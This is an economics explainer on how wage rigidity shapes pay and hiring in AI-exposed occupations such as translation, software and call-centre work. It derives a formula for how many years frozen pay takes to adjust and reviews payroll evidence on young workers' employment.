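If AI has permanently lowered the value of an occupation's work, base pay is the better measure because changes in it last longer than changes in bonuses. Grigsby and colleagues found that when a worker's base pay was above its usual level one year, more than three-quarters of the difference remained the next year, while almost none did for bonuses. Total earnings are the better measure of how far an employer can lower pay in the first year or so, since, as Elsby and Solon point out, a firm can pay someone less without changing the base rate.

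### Rigidity by occupation and by firm

Published estimates for single occupations are hard to find, and those for broad occupational groups vary little. Elsby and Solon cite British figures for 2011–12 in which at least 20 per cent of workers who stayed in their jobs in every major occupational group had lower hourly earnings than a year before. These figures use the measure of pay that exaggerates cuts, so they are better evidence of how similar the groups are than of how flexible pay is in any of them.

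The similarity makes sense if firms set raises for the whole workforce. In *Sticky Wage Norms and the Real Wage Cost of Unexpected Inflation*, Hurst, Patterson and colleagues (2026) used a large sample of American payroll records and found that most firms give most of their workers one standard annual raise. These raises changed little when inflation surged. They also found that 43 per cent of people who stayed at one firm throughout 2021–2024 lost real pay, by about 9 per cent on average.

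A standard raise can lower everyone's real wage at a firm without changing relative wages within it. If a publisher gives translators, editors and accountants the same 2 per cent raise, translation becomes no cheaper relative to the other work. A planner should therefore check whether an occupation exposed to AI gets less than the firm's standard raise. If it does, its relative pay is adjusting even without pay cuts.

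Some evidence suggests that firms treat workers differently when they cut pay. In Washington State, most workers whose pay was cut were at firms that cut pay for 10 to 50 per cent of their job-stayers. These cuts may reflect individual bonuses more than lower rates for an occupation, because they were more common among the better-paid half of each firm's staff, where bonuses are larger. They therefore may not contradict Bewley's finding that employers never cut pay only for the type of labour in surplus.

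### Why new hires matter most

If machine drafts reduce the value of a new translator's work to $54,000 a year, the publisher can still hire one at that salary, even if its current translators stay on $60,000. But if it must pay the newcomer $60,000 too, it will leave the post empty. Young people's chances of entering the occupation therefore depend mainly on starting pay.

Even starting pay is an imperfect measure, because a firm hires someone for several years. Basu and House (2016), in *Allocative and Remitted Wages*, distinguish the remitted wage, what the worker receives this month, from the allocative wage, the cost that guides the firm's decision to employ someone. Suppose a translator's work is worth $66,000 in good years and $54,000 in bad ones, and the two are equally common. The publisher can pay $60,000 every year and break even over the whole job. The remitted wage looks completely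 rigid, but that rigidity doesn't cause anyone to lose a job.

This argument, which goes back to the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, is much weaker for AI than for recessions. If the work is worth $54,000 from now on, an employer who pays $60,000 loses money every year, with no good years to make up for it.

Basu and House also use the "user cost of labour", which is the additional cost of hiring someone now instead of a year later. Suppose people hired in a recession start on $57,000 and earn $58,000 in each of the next three years, while those hired a year later earn $60,000 throughout. Ignoring interest, the user cost is $57,000 minus the $2,000 saved in each of those three years, which is $51,000. Starting pay has fallen by 5 per cent from its usual $60,000, but the user cost has fallen by 15 per cent.

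In a declining occupation, the same arithmetic can discourage hiring. If the publisher expects starting pay to be $58,000 next year, a translator hired today at $60,000, whose pay then freezes, will cost $2,000 more in each of the following three years than one hired next year. The user cost of hiring now is therefore $66,000. The publisher would do better to wait, even though starting pay is falling freely. None of these economists applied the idea to AI, but it suggests that flexible starting pay may not keep firms hiring while they expect that pay to keep falling.

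### Can firms pay newcomers less?

Basu and House think the wage that guides employment is flexible. Using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows a group of Americans over time, they estimated how pay responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Average hourly earnings hardly moved with the business cycle, but new hires' wages and the user cost of labour responded strongly. They concluded that rigid prices probably matter substantially more than rigid wages in economic fluctuations.

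Surveys of workers seldom identify the exact job, which weakens this evidence. *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (Hazell and Taska, 2023) gives the example of an economy with only bankers and baristas. If firms hire more baristas, the average starting wage falls even though neither job pays less.

Hazell and Taska avoided this problem by following the wage in successive adverts for the same job title at the same workplace. They used online vacancies collected by Burning Glass Technologies from January 2010 to June 2020. In a given quarter, the posted wage had about a 12 per cent chance of rising and a 4 per cent chance of falling. Posted wages rose by about 1.4 per cent when unemployment in a state fell by one percentage point, but they did not fall when unemployment rose.

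Grigsby and colleagues tested the same idea by comparing people who changed employers with workers of a similar age and previous wage who were already at the new firm. During the recession, the newcomers' pay growth fell by only about 0.2 percentage points relative to that of their matched colleagues. Both results fit Bewley's account of the internal pay structure.

Hazell and Taska's posted-wage data covered only about 0.8 per cent of American vacancies after they removed adverts without a single wage or enough information about the job. Adverts also don't show what the recruit finally accepted, but they found similar rigidity in occupations where bargaining is rare, so hidden bargaining is unlikely to explain the result. The main downturn in their data was the start of the pandemic, when many people were also unable or unwilling to work, but the pattern held when they used only earlier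 years.

On balance, the studies that track particular jobs are more convincing than those that track average starting pay. A planner should therefore assume that starting pay will be slow to fall in full-time jobs with a stable title, but this assumption is less safe if AI changes the job itself. An employer who stops advertising for a "translator" at $60,000 and starts advertising for a "post-editor" at $50,000 has lowered starting pay, yet the posted wage for each title may look rigid. Hazell and Taska found similar rigidity in the average wage that each workplace advertised, so employers do not seem to have cut pay this way much in ordinary business cycles, although AI gives them a better reason to do so.

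### Salaried software jobs

Base salaries are the first thing to measure, but they leave out more of total pay in software than in most occupations. Across the American workforce, bonuses make up about 5 per cent of earnings at the 80th percentile of base pay and 16 per cent at the 99th. An engineer with a $150,000 salary and a usual bonus of $15,000 takes a 9 per cent pay cut if the employer drops the bonus and leaves the salary unchanged. When Grigsby and colleagues included bonuses, the share of job-stayers whose pay fell in a year rose to 16 per cent. An employer can cut pay this way only by the amount of the bonus.

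Company shares are harder to track. The ADP records show when employees cash in stock options but not when the firm grants them, so a firm could grant fewer options without the cut showing up in measured pay. A planner would need the value of new grants each year.

Adverts that give a salary range can also hide flexibility. A firm can leave the range at $120,000–$160,000 and offer new engineers $125,000 instead of $150,000. Hazell and Taska's results were similar when they included the midpoints of such ranges, but actual offers are better evidence because they show where in the range people start.

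Employers sometimes cut salaries too. During the Great Recession, 6.6 per cent of salaried job-stayers took a cut in base pay, nearly double the average for 2008–2016. Firms that were losing employees were more likely to make these cuts than stable or growing firms, so salaries are not fully rigid in a shrinking business.

### Hourly call-centre jobs

Hourly pay is easier to measure because the employer records the rate directly. Bonuses are also negligible for most low-paid workers, so if the rate is frozen, total pay for an hour's work usually is too. The planner should leave out overtime and shift premiums, because earnings that include them can fall just because someone switches from nights to days.

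Allowing for other differences, Schaefer and Singleton found that hourly job-stayers had a 34 per cent chance of a pay freeze in firms with up to 50 employees, but 15 per cent in firms with more than 5,000. The difference came mostly from small firms giving fewer moderate raises, rather than making fewer cuts. Results from a large call-centre company may therefore not apply to a small contractor.

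Starting rates matter more where people leave often. If a call centre replaces 40 per cent of its staff each year and pays newcomers 10 per cent less, the average rate falls by 4 per cent in a year, even though nobody takes a pay cut. The best way to check whether starting pay is rigid is to track the advertised rate for the same job title at the same site. If the rate stays the same while the number of adverts falls, the centre may be cutting hiring instead of pay, although AI could also have reduced the number of calls that need a person at any wage.

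### Unionised and minimum-wage jobs

Where a union agreement or a legal minimum sets pay, counting freezes can make pay look more flexible than it is. British job-stayers covered by a collective agreement were less likely than others to have either a cut or a freeze, and in Sweden almost no blue-collar job-stayers had either. Agreements that give everyone a raise each year produce this pattern. Pay under such agreements is still rigid, since a guaranteed 3 per cent raise holds relative pay up more firmly than a freeze does.

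For jobs covered by a collective agreement, the planner should read the agreement and note its scheduled raises, its expiry date, and whether new hires can start on a lower pay scale. Pay may be unable to adjust to AI until the agreement expires.

A minimum wage stops pay from falling below the legal rate, whatever workers earned last year. Employers can't pay new hires less than this, however many people apply, so the internal pay structure doesn't change the limit. The useful measure is the share of workers whose pay is at the minimum or below its next scheduled level, because their money wages will rise even if the value of their work falls. Portugal's wage freezes show how a legal ban on pay cuts affects workers who stay in their jobs, but a minimum wage is stricter for hiring because it also covers new hires.

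### Freelance translation and writing

A freelancer negotiates a rate for each job, so there is no salary to freeze and every contract is in effect a new hire. Rates can therefore fall within one round of contracts, as they did for the subtitle translator.

Employees who change jobs are a rough comparison, because they also get a new pay rate. In the ADP records, 38 per cent of them had lower base pay than a year earlier, by an average of 18.5 per cent. Very few job changers had exactly the same base pay. They moved between employers, often by choice, so the figures show how far pay can move when an employer sets a new rate, but they don't measure how much AI would lower it.

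To measure rigidity for freelancers, a planner should compare what the same client pays for similar work over time, converting each payment to an hourly rate. Suppose a translator used to earn $100 for a document that took four hours, and now earns $50 to correct a machine draft in two and a half hours. The price of the document has halved, but hourly pay has fallen only 20 per cent, from $25 to $20. The planner also needs the number of paid hours, because a freelancer with a steady rate and half as much work has lost half their income.

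Platform averages are also biased by who leaves. If the writers who charge least leave first, the average posted rate may rise even while every remaining writer earns less than before. Tracking the same writers over time, including those who stop getting work, avoids this bias.

### Errors in both directions

Changes in who is employed can distort figures for salaried pay in the same way. Suppose the publisher has six senior translators on $66,000 and four juniors on $51,000, so the average is $60,000. If the juniors leave and are not replaced, average pay rises by 10 per cent without a raise for anyone. An AI tool that mainly replaces junior work could make an occupation's pay look rigid, or even rising, whatever is happening to individual wages. ADP Research reported that economy-wide pay for new hires jumped in January 2026 after a long freeze, but a change in the mix of jobs could also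 produce such a jump.

Other mistakes make pay look too flexible. If a record shows only that someone stayed at the same firm, a move to an easier job at lower pay will count as a pay cut. British employers report whether a person has kept the same role, so Schaefer and Singleton could exclude these moves. Changes in recorded hours can also make a steady salary look like a raise in hourly pay if hours fall, or a cut if they rise.

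Some errors make pay look too rigid:

- Workers round their answers in surveys, so small changes disappear. One American survey put freezes at 40 to 50 per cent.
- Annual records miss a cut that the employer reverses within the year, as some did for high earners during the pandemic.
- Base pay leaves out benefits. Employer contributions to health insurance and pensions make up about 8 per cent of the typical American worker's total compensation, and an employer might reduce these first.

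High inflation can hide wage rigidity. In Britain in 1979–80, when inflation was around 20 per cent, only 0.4 per cent of job-stayers had their pay frozen and 4.9 per cent took a cut. Employers had little need to do either, so the figures are almost no guide to what they would have done if prices had been stable. Measurements from high-inflation years need to be compared with those from years of lower inflation.

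A pay freeze does not prove that the employer wanted to pay less. The notional wage may not have changed much, or the firm may have promised steady pay over several years. Schaefer and Singleton found that freezes were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely in shrinking firms than in growing ones, but they could not tell whether frozen pay had caused the job losses or falling demand had caused both. Before treating a frozen wage as a binding floor, a planner should look for signs that the employer would pay less if it could, such as lower offers to contractors for the same work.

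## Estimating how long an occupation's pay would take to adjust

If employers rarely cut pay in an occupation, its relative wage has to fall mainly through pay freezes while wages elsewhere rise. A planner can estimate how many years that would take from how far the relative wage has to fall and how fast wages are growing elsewhere. But AI doesn't lower the market wage in every occupation, so the planner first needs to determine whether the market wage in this one would rise or fall.

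### Which way AI moves the market wage

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that whether an occupation's pay rises or falls depends on which tasks machines take over. Workers must be able to do all the tasks that remain in the job. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, people with less training can do the rest, so more of them compete for the job and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

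Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Accounting clerks lost some basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving. Their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost skilled tasks such as computing prices but kept the counting and stocking. Their average real pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

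Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They rated each task's expertise by how specialised the words in its official description are, then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 per cent, and pay fell by a similar proportion when expertise fell. They acknowledge that higher productivity is another possible reason why the number of accounting clerks fell, since employers may have needed fewer of them.

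The number of tasks has a separate effect. Occupations that lost tasks shrank, but their wages did not generally fall. An occupation can therefore lose many jobs to AI without its market wage falling, in which case there is no pay adjustment to wait for.

In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the idea to software engineers. AI automates senior engineers' fairly simple tasks, such as boilerplate code and routine debugging, so their pay will probably rise. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert part of the job. The framework predicts lower pay for them, but possibly more jobs, as people with weaker technical skills enter the field. A planner should therefore treat junior and senior engineers as separate occupations.

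The prediction for junior engineers assumes that starting pay can fall. If it can't, employers have little reason to hire the less skilled people who now qualify, and may never create the additional jobs. Wage rigidity would then do harm without anyone losing a job, so layoff counts wouldn't include it.

The effect on translators' pay probably depends on the type of text. Many bilingual people could correct a machine draft of a product manual, so pay for that work should fall. Correcting a draft of a contract still takes legal knowledge, and pay for people who have it might stay level or rise.

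The speed of adoption also affects how far pay has to fall. In the model in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025), some people move to other work when demand for their occupation drops, which leaves fewer people competing for the remaining jobs and limits the fall in pay. Such moves are slow, partly because AI affects occupations that need similar skills, so the jobs people could most easily move to are losing demand too. Using American data for 1976–2019, Fan estimated a short-run elasticity of 0.07. If pay in another group of occupations rises by 10 per cent relative to a worker's own, the number of people who move there rises by only about 0.7 per cent relative to the number who stay.

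Older forms of automation spread gradually, and Fan estimates that changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the relative fall in demand, while the other third lowered relative pay. Even so, a pay gap of up to 50 per cent opened between occupations where machines could do every task and those where they could do none. In Fan's simulation of AI reaching the same scale by 2030, changes in employment absorbed less than a third of the fall in demand at first, and another third over the next two decades.

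Suppose that a fall in demand would lower an occupation's relative wage by 30 per cent if nobody could leave. On Fan's estimates, the wage would fall by about 10 per cent if adoption were gradual. If adoption were rapid, it would fall by more than 20 per cent at first and then partly recover. Fan's scenario is not a forecast, and its exposure scores came from asking GPT-4o, released in 2024, which tasks AI could do. Wages in Fan's model are flexible, so these figures are estimates of the notional wage rather than of what employers would actually pay. A planner needs the notional wage to work out how long a freeze would last.

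### The freeze formula

Let *d* be the share by which the relative wage has to fall, and *g* the annual growth rate of money wages in the rest of the economy. If the occupation's pay is frozen, its relative wage after T years is 1/(1 + g)^T of what it was at the start. The adjustment is complete when this equals 1 − d. Taking logarithms gives

T = −ln(1 − d) / ln(1 + g)

This formula is simple arithmetic for a pay freeze, and Akerlof, Dickens and Perry did not publish it. It assumes that the market wage falls once and that no employer cuts pay. The table shows how many years the adjustment takes for several values of d and g.

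| Required fall in relative wage | 2% wage growth | 3.5% wage growth | 5% wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 18.0 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 35.0 | 20.1 | 14.2 |

Adoption speed can greatly affect how long pay takes to adjust. At 3.5 per cent wage growth, the 10 per cent fall from gradual adoption takes about three years, while a 20 per cent fall takes six and a half.

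A real employer could easily take even longer, because long freezes damage morale, as Bewley's informants warned, and many firms give all their staff one standard raise. If the occupation's pay grows at rate r, ln(1 + g) in the formula becomes ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + r). With general wage growth of 3.5 per cent a year, a 20 per cent adjustment takes 6.5 years with a pay freeze, 9.1 years with raises of 1 per cent a year, and 15.3 years with raises of 2 per cent.

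A small pay cut at the start shortens the adjustment. If the publisher could first lower its translators' total pay by 5 per cent, for example by dropping a bonus, a 20 per cent adjustment would take 5 years instead of 6.5. Few employers cut base pay, so the formula's result is a reasonable first estimate of the minimum adjustment time for people who stay in their jobs.

### Choosing the rate of wage growth

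The formula uses wage growth rather than inflation because a frozen wage falls behind other wages at the rate those wages grow. Inflation is what makes a freeze painful, but it equals wage growth only when real wages are flat.

Real wages are falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows that private-sector wages and salaries in the United States rose by 3.1 per cent in the year to September 2026, but fell by 0.6 per cent after inflation. Consumer prices rose by 3.7 per cent over the same year (EconoTimes, *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month*, 2026). There is no 12-month rate for October because the previous year's government shutdown left the Bureau without an October 2025 figure to compare with (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026).

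At 3.1 per cent wage growth, a 20 per cent fall in relative pay takes 7.3 years. A planner who used 3.7 per cent inflation instead would get 6.1 years, which is more than a year too short. If both rates continued for 7.3 years, a translator on frozen pay would lose 23 per cent of their purchasing power while their relative pay fell by 20 per cent. Prices rose by 22 per cent in the five years to October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, 2026), so pay frozen throughout that period would have lost 18 per cent of its purchasing power.

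Prices can matter directly to an employer, who compares pay with what the work brings in. If translation prices rose by 3.7 per cent a year, translators on frozen pay would become cheaper at that rate relative to what the publisher earns from their work. But machine drafts will probably hold translation prices down, and a planner should allow for that in d.

Average hourly earnings, another common measure of wage growth, rose by 3 per cent in the year to November, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. As the economist Guy Berger explains in *“Q3” Employment Cost Index (Preview)* (2026), average hourly earnings are total pay divided by total hours, so their growth slows if most new jobs are badly paid. The Employment Cost Index adjusts for changes in the mix of industries and occupations, so it is the better choice for this purpose.

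Wage growth might slow further. Pay in job adverts on Indeed was 2.4 per cent higher in June 2026 than a year before, and Indeed Hiring Lab finds that advertised pay tends to lead the official index by about seven months. If wages grew by 2.4 per cent a year, the 20 per cent adjustment would take 9.4 years, two years longer than at the September rate.

Unionised workers' wages rose by 4.3 per cent in the year to September, against 3 per cent for other workers. In an occupation with typical union raises, relative pay is rising, so the formula gives no adjustment date.

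Benefit costs can also still rise during a pay freeze. Private-sector benefit costs rose by 3.9 per cent over the year, and an economist quoted in Reuters' *Slower wage growth curbs US labor costs in third quarter* (2026) said health insurance costs were rising at their fastest rate since 2005. Total costs for employers who pay for health insurance will therefore adjust more slowly than pay.

### An occupation of 100,000 people

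A planner cannot work out from the adjustment time how many jobs are missing in the meantime. Suppose AI has made the work of an occupation of 100,000 people less valuable. Employers would still want all 100,000 if their relative wage were 20 per cent lower, but they freeze pay instead of cutting it.

The number of missing jobs depends on the elasticity of labour demand. An elasticity of 0.5 is near the middle of the range in Hamermesh's survey of firms and industries. At that elasticity, employers want 100,000 × 0.8^0.5, or about 89,400 people, so employment starts 10.6 per cent short. The gap narrows as other wages rise. With 3.5 per cent wage growth, about 5,800 jobs are still missing after three years and none after 6.5 years.

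Adding up the missing jobs over the whole period gives a loss of about 35,000 job-years, where a job-year is one job missing for one year. A planner can check this roughly by treating the loss as a triangle: 10,600 jobs, multiplied by 6.5 years and divided by two, is about 34,000. The exact calculation, with ε for the elasticity, D for −ln(1 − d) and λ for ln(1 + g), is

job-years lost = 100,000 × [D − (1 − e^(−εD))/ε] / λ

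With an elasticity of 1, employment starts 20 per cent short and the loss almost doubles.

| General wage growth | Years to adjust | Job-years lost, elasticity 0.5 | Job-years lost, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.3 | 61,000 | 117,000 |
| 3.1% (year to September 2026) | 7.3 | 39,000 | 76,000 |
| 3.5% | 6.5 | 35,000 | 67,000 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 25,000 | 47,000 |

The elasticity affects the estimate about as much as wage growth does, and it is harder to measure. AI may also have raised it, so the right-hand column could be more accurate for some occupations.

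The loss of 35,000 job-years covers only the jobs that would exist at the lower wage but not at the frozen one. It does not measure how long people spend unemployed, because some of those affected will find work in other occupations within weeks and others may leave the labour force. If AI also cuts the number of workers employers want at the lower wage from 100,000 to 80,000, those 20,000 jobs are lost however flexible pay is, and a planner has to count them separately.

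The calculation assumes that employers cut staff immediately. If 15 per cent of staff leave each year, employers can instead stop hiring and let the workforce shrink. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.5 per cent wage growth, the workforce shrinks enough in about seven months. Employers then resume hiring at roughly the usual rate, even though pay takes nearly six more years to adjust. Nobody is laid off, and the total loss is about 32,000 job-years.

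If only 5 per cent leave each year, the hiring stop lasts about 20 months. Departures could be this low even where turnover is normally high, because wage rigidity makes people less likely to quit. The harm falls on people who were hoping to enter the occupation during those months.

Turnover reduces the job loss more if newcomers accept the market wage, because average pay then falls faster. If employers decide how many people to employ according to average pay, 15 per cent turnover cuts the loss from 35,000 job-years to about 26,000, and 40 per cent turnover, as in a busy call centre, cuts it to about 15,500. These reductions largely disappear where the internal pay structure keeps starting pay high.

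### When AI keeps improving

The formula assumes that AI lowers the market wage once. But AI tools improve every few months, so the wage employers would like to pay may still be falling while they wait for the frozen wage to catch up.

If the market's relative wage falls by a further share *m* each year, the gap closes at the rate ln(1 + g) + ln(1 − m) instead of ln(1 + g). The table uses a starting gap of 20 per cent and the current wage growth of 3.1 per cent.

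| Further fall in the market's relative wage each year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3 |
| 1% | 10.9 |
| 2% | 21.6 |
| 3% | Almost no progress |
| 4% | The gap widens |

If the market wage falls by 3 per cent a year, it falls about as fast as the freeze lowers relative pay. With an elasticity of 0.5, the occupation stays about 10,600 jobs short and loses about 106,000 job-years over a decade. This resembles the 1996 model, in which unemployment stays high because new shocks keep occurring, except that here the shocks all affect one occupation.

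The decline may eventually stop. Suppose the market wage falls by 20 per cent at once, then by 4 per cent a year for five years. The total fall is 35 per cent, and at 3.1 per cent wage growth, pay would take 14 years to adjust. A planner who measured only the first drop would have estimated about seven years.

The adjustment could be shorter if people leave the affected occupations. In Fan's scenario of rapid adoption, they leave gradually, which raises the market wage for those who remain. If the required fall in pay shrinks steadily from 20 per cent to 10 per cent over two decades, a freeze completes the adjustment in 6.1 years instead of 7.3. But this assumes that people leave, and those who still have jobs have a reason to stay if their frozen wage is higher than they could earn elsewhere.

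It makes sense to recalculate at least once a year, using new evidence on what employers would pay if they could. If d has risen since the last estimate despite the freeze, the occupation's pay is getting further from that level, and the planner should no longer assume the adjustment has an end date.

### When AI undercuts any feasible wage

The formula gives an answer for any value of d below 1, including some that make no sense as pay. A document that takes a translator four hours to translate from scratch costs $100 at $25 an hour. If a client can get a corrected machine draft for $50, a translator working without a machine has to accept $12.50 an hour to compete. Relative pay has to halve, which takes 23 years of frozen pay at current wage growth.

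If the client is happy with an uncorrected draft that costs $2, the translator has to accept 50 cents an hour. The formula gives 128 years for pay to fall that far, but nobody could live on such a wage, and minimum-wage laws would bar an employer from paying it. Even perfectly flexible pay wouldn't save this job, so wage rigidity explains little of its loss.

A planner can test for this by dividing the full cost of using AI for a piece of work, including any checking and the cost of mistakes, by the hours a person would need. The result is the highest hourly cost at which an unaided person can compete. If it is below the legal minimum wage, or below what people with similar skills will accept, the planner should leave that work out of the freeze calculation and treat the jobs as lost.

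Most occupations contain some work of each kind. A translator's employer may let AI handle internal emails alone, pay someone to correct drafts of manuals, and leave contracts almost entirely to people. In Autor and Thompson's framework, pay depends on the tasks that still require a person. Those tasks can change quickly. Autor and Thompson point out that teams of people and computers briefly played better chess than computers alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. They think customer service may be going the same way, and correcting machine drafts could follow.

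In the extreme case, AI does every task more cheaply than people can, and human labour is no longer scarce. Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously, but they are "highly confident" that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Even a moderate adjustment of 20 per cent, if it began now, would last until 2034 at current wage growth, four years past the date of their confident forecast.

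### Would flexible pay prevent too much automation?

Lower pay makes replacing people less profitable, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that flexible wages affect when over-automation occurs, not whether it does.

In their model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in labour costs. The displaced worker then spends less, which lowers sales at every firm in the sector. With ten equal firms, the one that automated bears only a tenth of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group, even if every manager can see what is happening.

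In one illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income. Replacing a worker therefore saves 70 per cent of a wage but removes spending worth 35 per cent of a wage. If there are very many firms, each ignores the lost spending almost entirely, and they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. If the cost of fitting AI into the business is moderate, they automate 70 per cent of tasks instead of 35 per cent.

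Now suppose wages fall by 20 per cent while the cost of AI stays the same. By the same formulas, firms automate 50 per cent of tasks, although 22 per cent would be best for them jointly. Flexible pay has prevented the automation of a fifth of all tasks, which is a large benefit. But excess automation has fallen only from 35 percentage points to 28, because each firm still ignores most of the spending that is lost when it automates.

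Wages could in principle fall far enough to stop automation. With ten firms and the same assumptions, they would have to fall by 69 per cent, to within about 4 per cent of the cost of AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic" solution, because people keep their jobs but earn little more than AI costs.

The argument is sound given its assumptions, but it is theoretical and doesn't measure how much firms over-automate. It also depends on workers spending much of their income on what their own sector sells. Translators spend almost nothing on translations, so if AI displaces only them, their employers lose hardly any sales and there is almost no excess automation. The result becomes relevant if AI displaces people across much of the economy at once, because firms then lose customers who used to work for other firms.

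## Checking whether pay or hiring is adjusting in AI-exposed jobs

In American occupations with high AI exposure, hiring has changed much more than pay since late 2022. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it for, depending on the measure. A binding wage floor could produce this pattern, but so could several other causes. A planner has to tell them apart before assuming that pay in an occupation has yet to adjust.

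### What each explanation predicts

When employers want to pay workers in an occupation less but won't cut their money wages, those workers should get more pay freezes than other workers. Their relative pay then falls slowly as wages rise elsewhere. Employers also hire fewer people, though layoffs may not rise, and people trying to enter the occupation take longer to find a job, even if they would accept lower pay.

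If pay is flexible, relative pay, especially for new hires, falls soon after AI lowers the value of the work. Employment may still fall, but by less than it would if pay were rigid.

Hiring could also have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates in the United States began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many firms, particularly in technology, had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that. Having fewer junior workers can also hide a fall in pay, because it raises the average.

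| Explanation | Pay in exposed jobs | Hiring and employment | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding wage floor | More freezes; starting pay holds; relative pay falls slowly | Hiring falls and searches lengthen | Applicants would accept less than the job pays |
| Flexible pay | Relative pay falls soon, most for new hires | Smaller fall in employment | Employers advertise the same job for less |
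| Higher interest rates | Could hold or fall | Hiring falls from 2022 | Hiring recovers as rates come down |
| Earlier over-hiring | Could hold or fall | Hiring falls, mostly in technology | The fall stops near the pre-pandemic level |
| Changes in who remains employed | Average pay holds or rises | Fewer juniors | The effect disappears when researchers follow the same people |

### The gap among young workers

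The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records up to June 2026. Its main figures cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, as rated by GPT-4.

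Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent.

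The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and among young workers this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Most of the change would therefore not appear in layoff figures.

Young people's employment also fell most where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how people use AI from records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of automating use was one standard deviation higher. They found no such decline where people mainly used AI to assist their own work. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that difference.

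### What the payroll study found about pay

In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment has adjusted much more than base pay. They first compared inflation-adjusted average base pay and found little difference by age or AI exposure. Because a fall in junior hiring could distort those averages, they then looked separately at job-stayers and new hires.

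Among job-stayers, real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, but this happened at all ages, whereas only young workers' employment fell behind. Real starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure for young people, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older new hires. The pay differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but do not determine which is right. AI may be lowering pay where it replaces expert tasks and raising it where it replaces simple ones, so the effects cancel out, as Autor and Thompson's framework allows. Or pay may be slow to adjust, as studies by Davis and Krolikowski and by Hazell and Taska found in other settings.

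The pay results fit a simple wage freeze less well than they first seem to. If employers had frozen pay in exposed occupations in November 2022 while other wages grew by 3.5 per cent a year, relative pay would have fallen by nearly 12 per cent by June 2026, which would be hard to miss. Most exposed workers have probably kept getting raises almost as large as everyone else's.

One possible reason is that many firms give all their staff the same annual raise, as Hurst, Patterson and colleagues found. Relative pay would then be even more rigid than Akerlof, Dickens and Perry's model assumes. Another possible reason is that the notional wage has not fallen much for people already in these jobs. The starting-pay result is better evidence for rigidity, because hiring of young workers fell without a visible fall in the pay employers offered them.

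Because the study covers only base pay, it would miss cuts to bonuses, commission or company stock. It also reports average pay rather than the share of workers whose money wages were frozen, so it does not directly test for a wage floor.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The timing of the hiring slowdown is the main reason to doubt that AI caused it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that employment fell later because firms stopped replacing people who left. Slower hiring especially affects the results of a study of 22- to 25-year-olds, because people constantly age out of this narrow group and only new hires can replace them.

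Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how strongly each occupation had responded to past rate changes. For ages 22–25, the adjustment only reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

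Over-hiring explains part of the decline. For young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so a correction in technology hiring cannot explain all of the decline.

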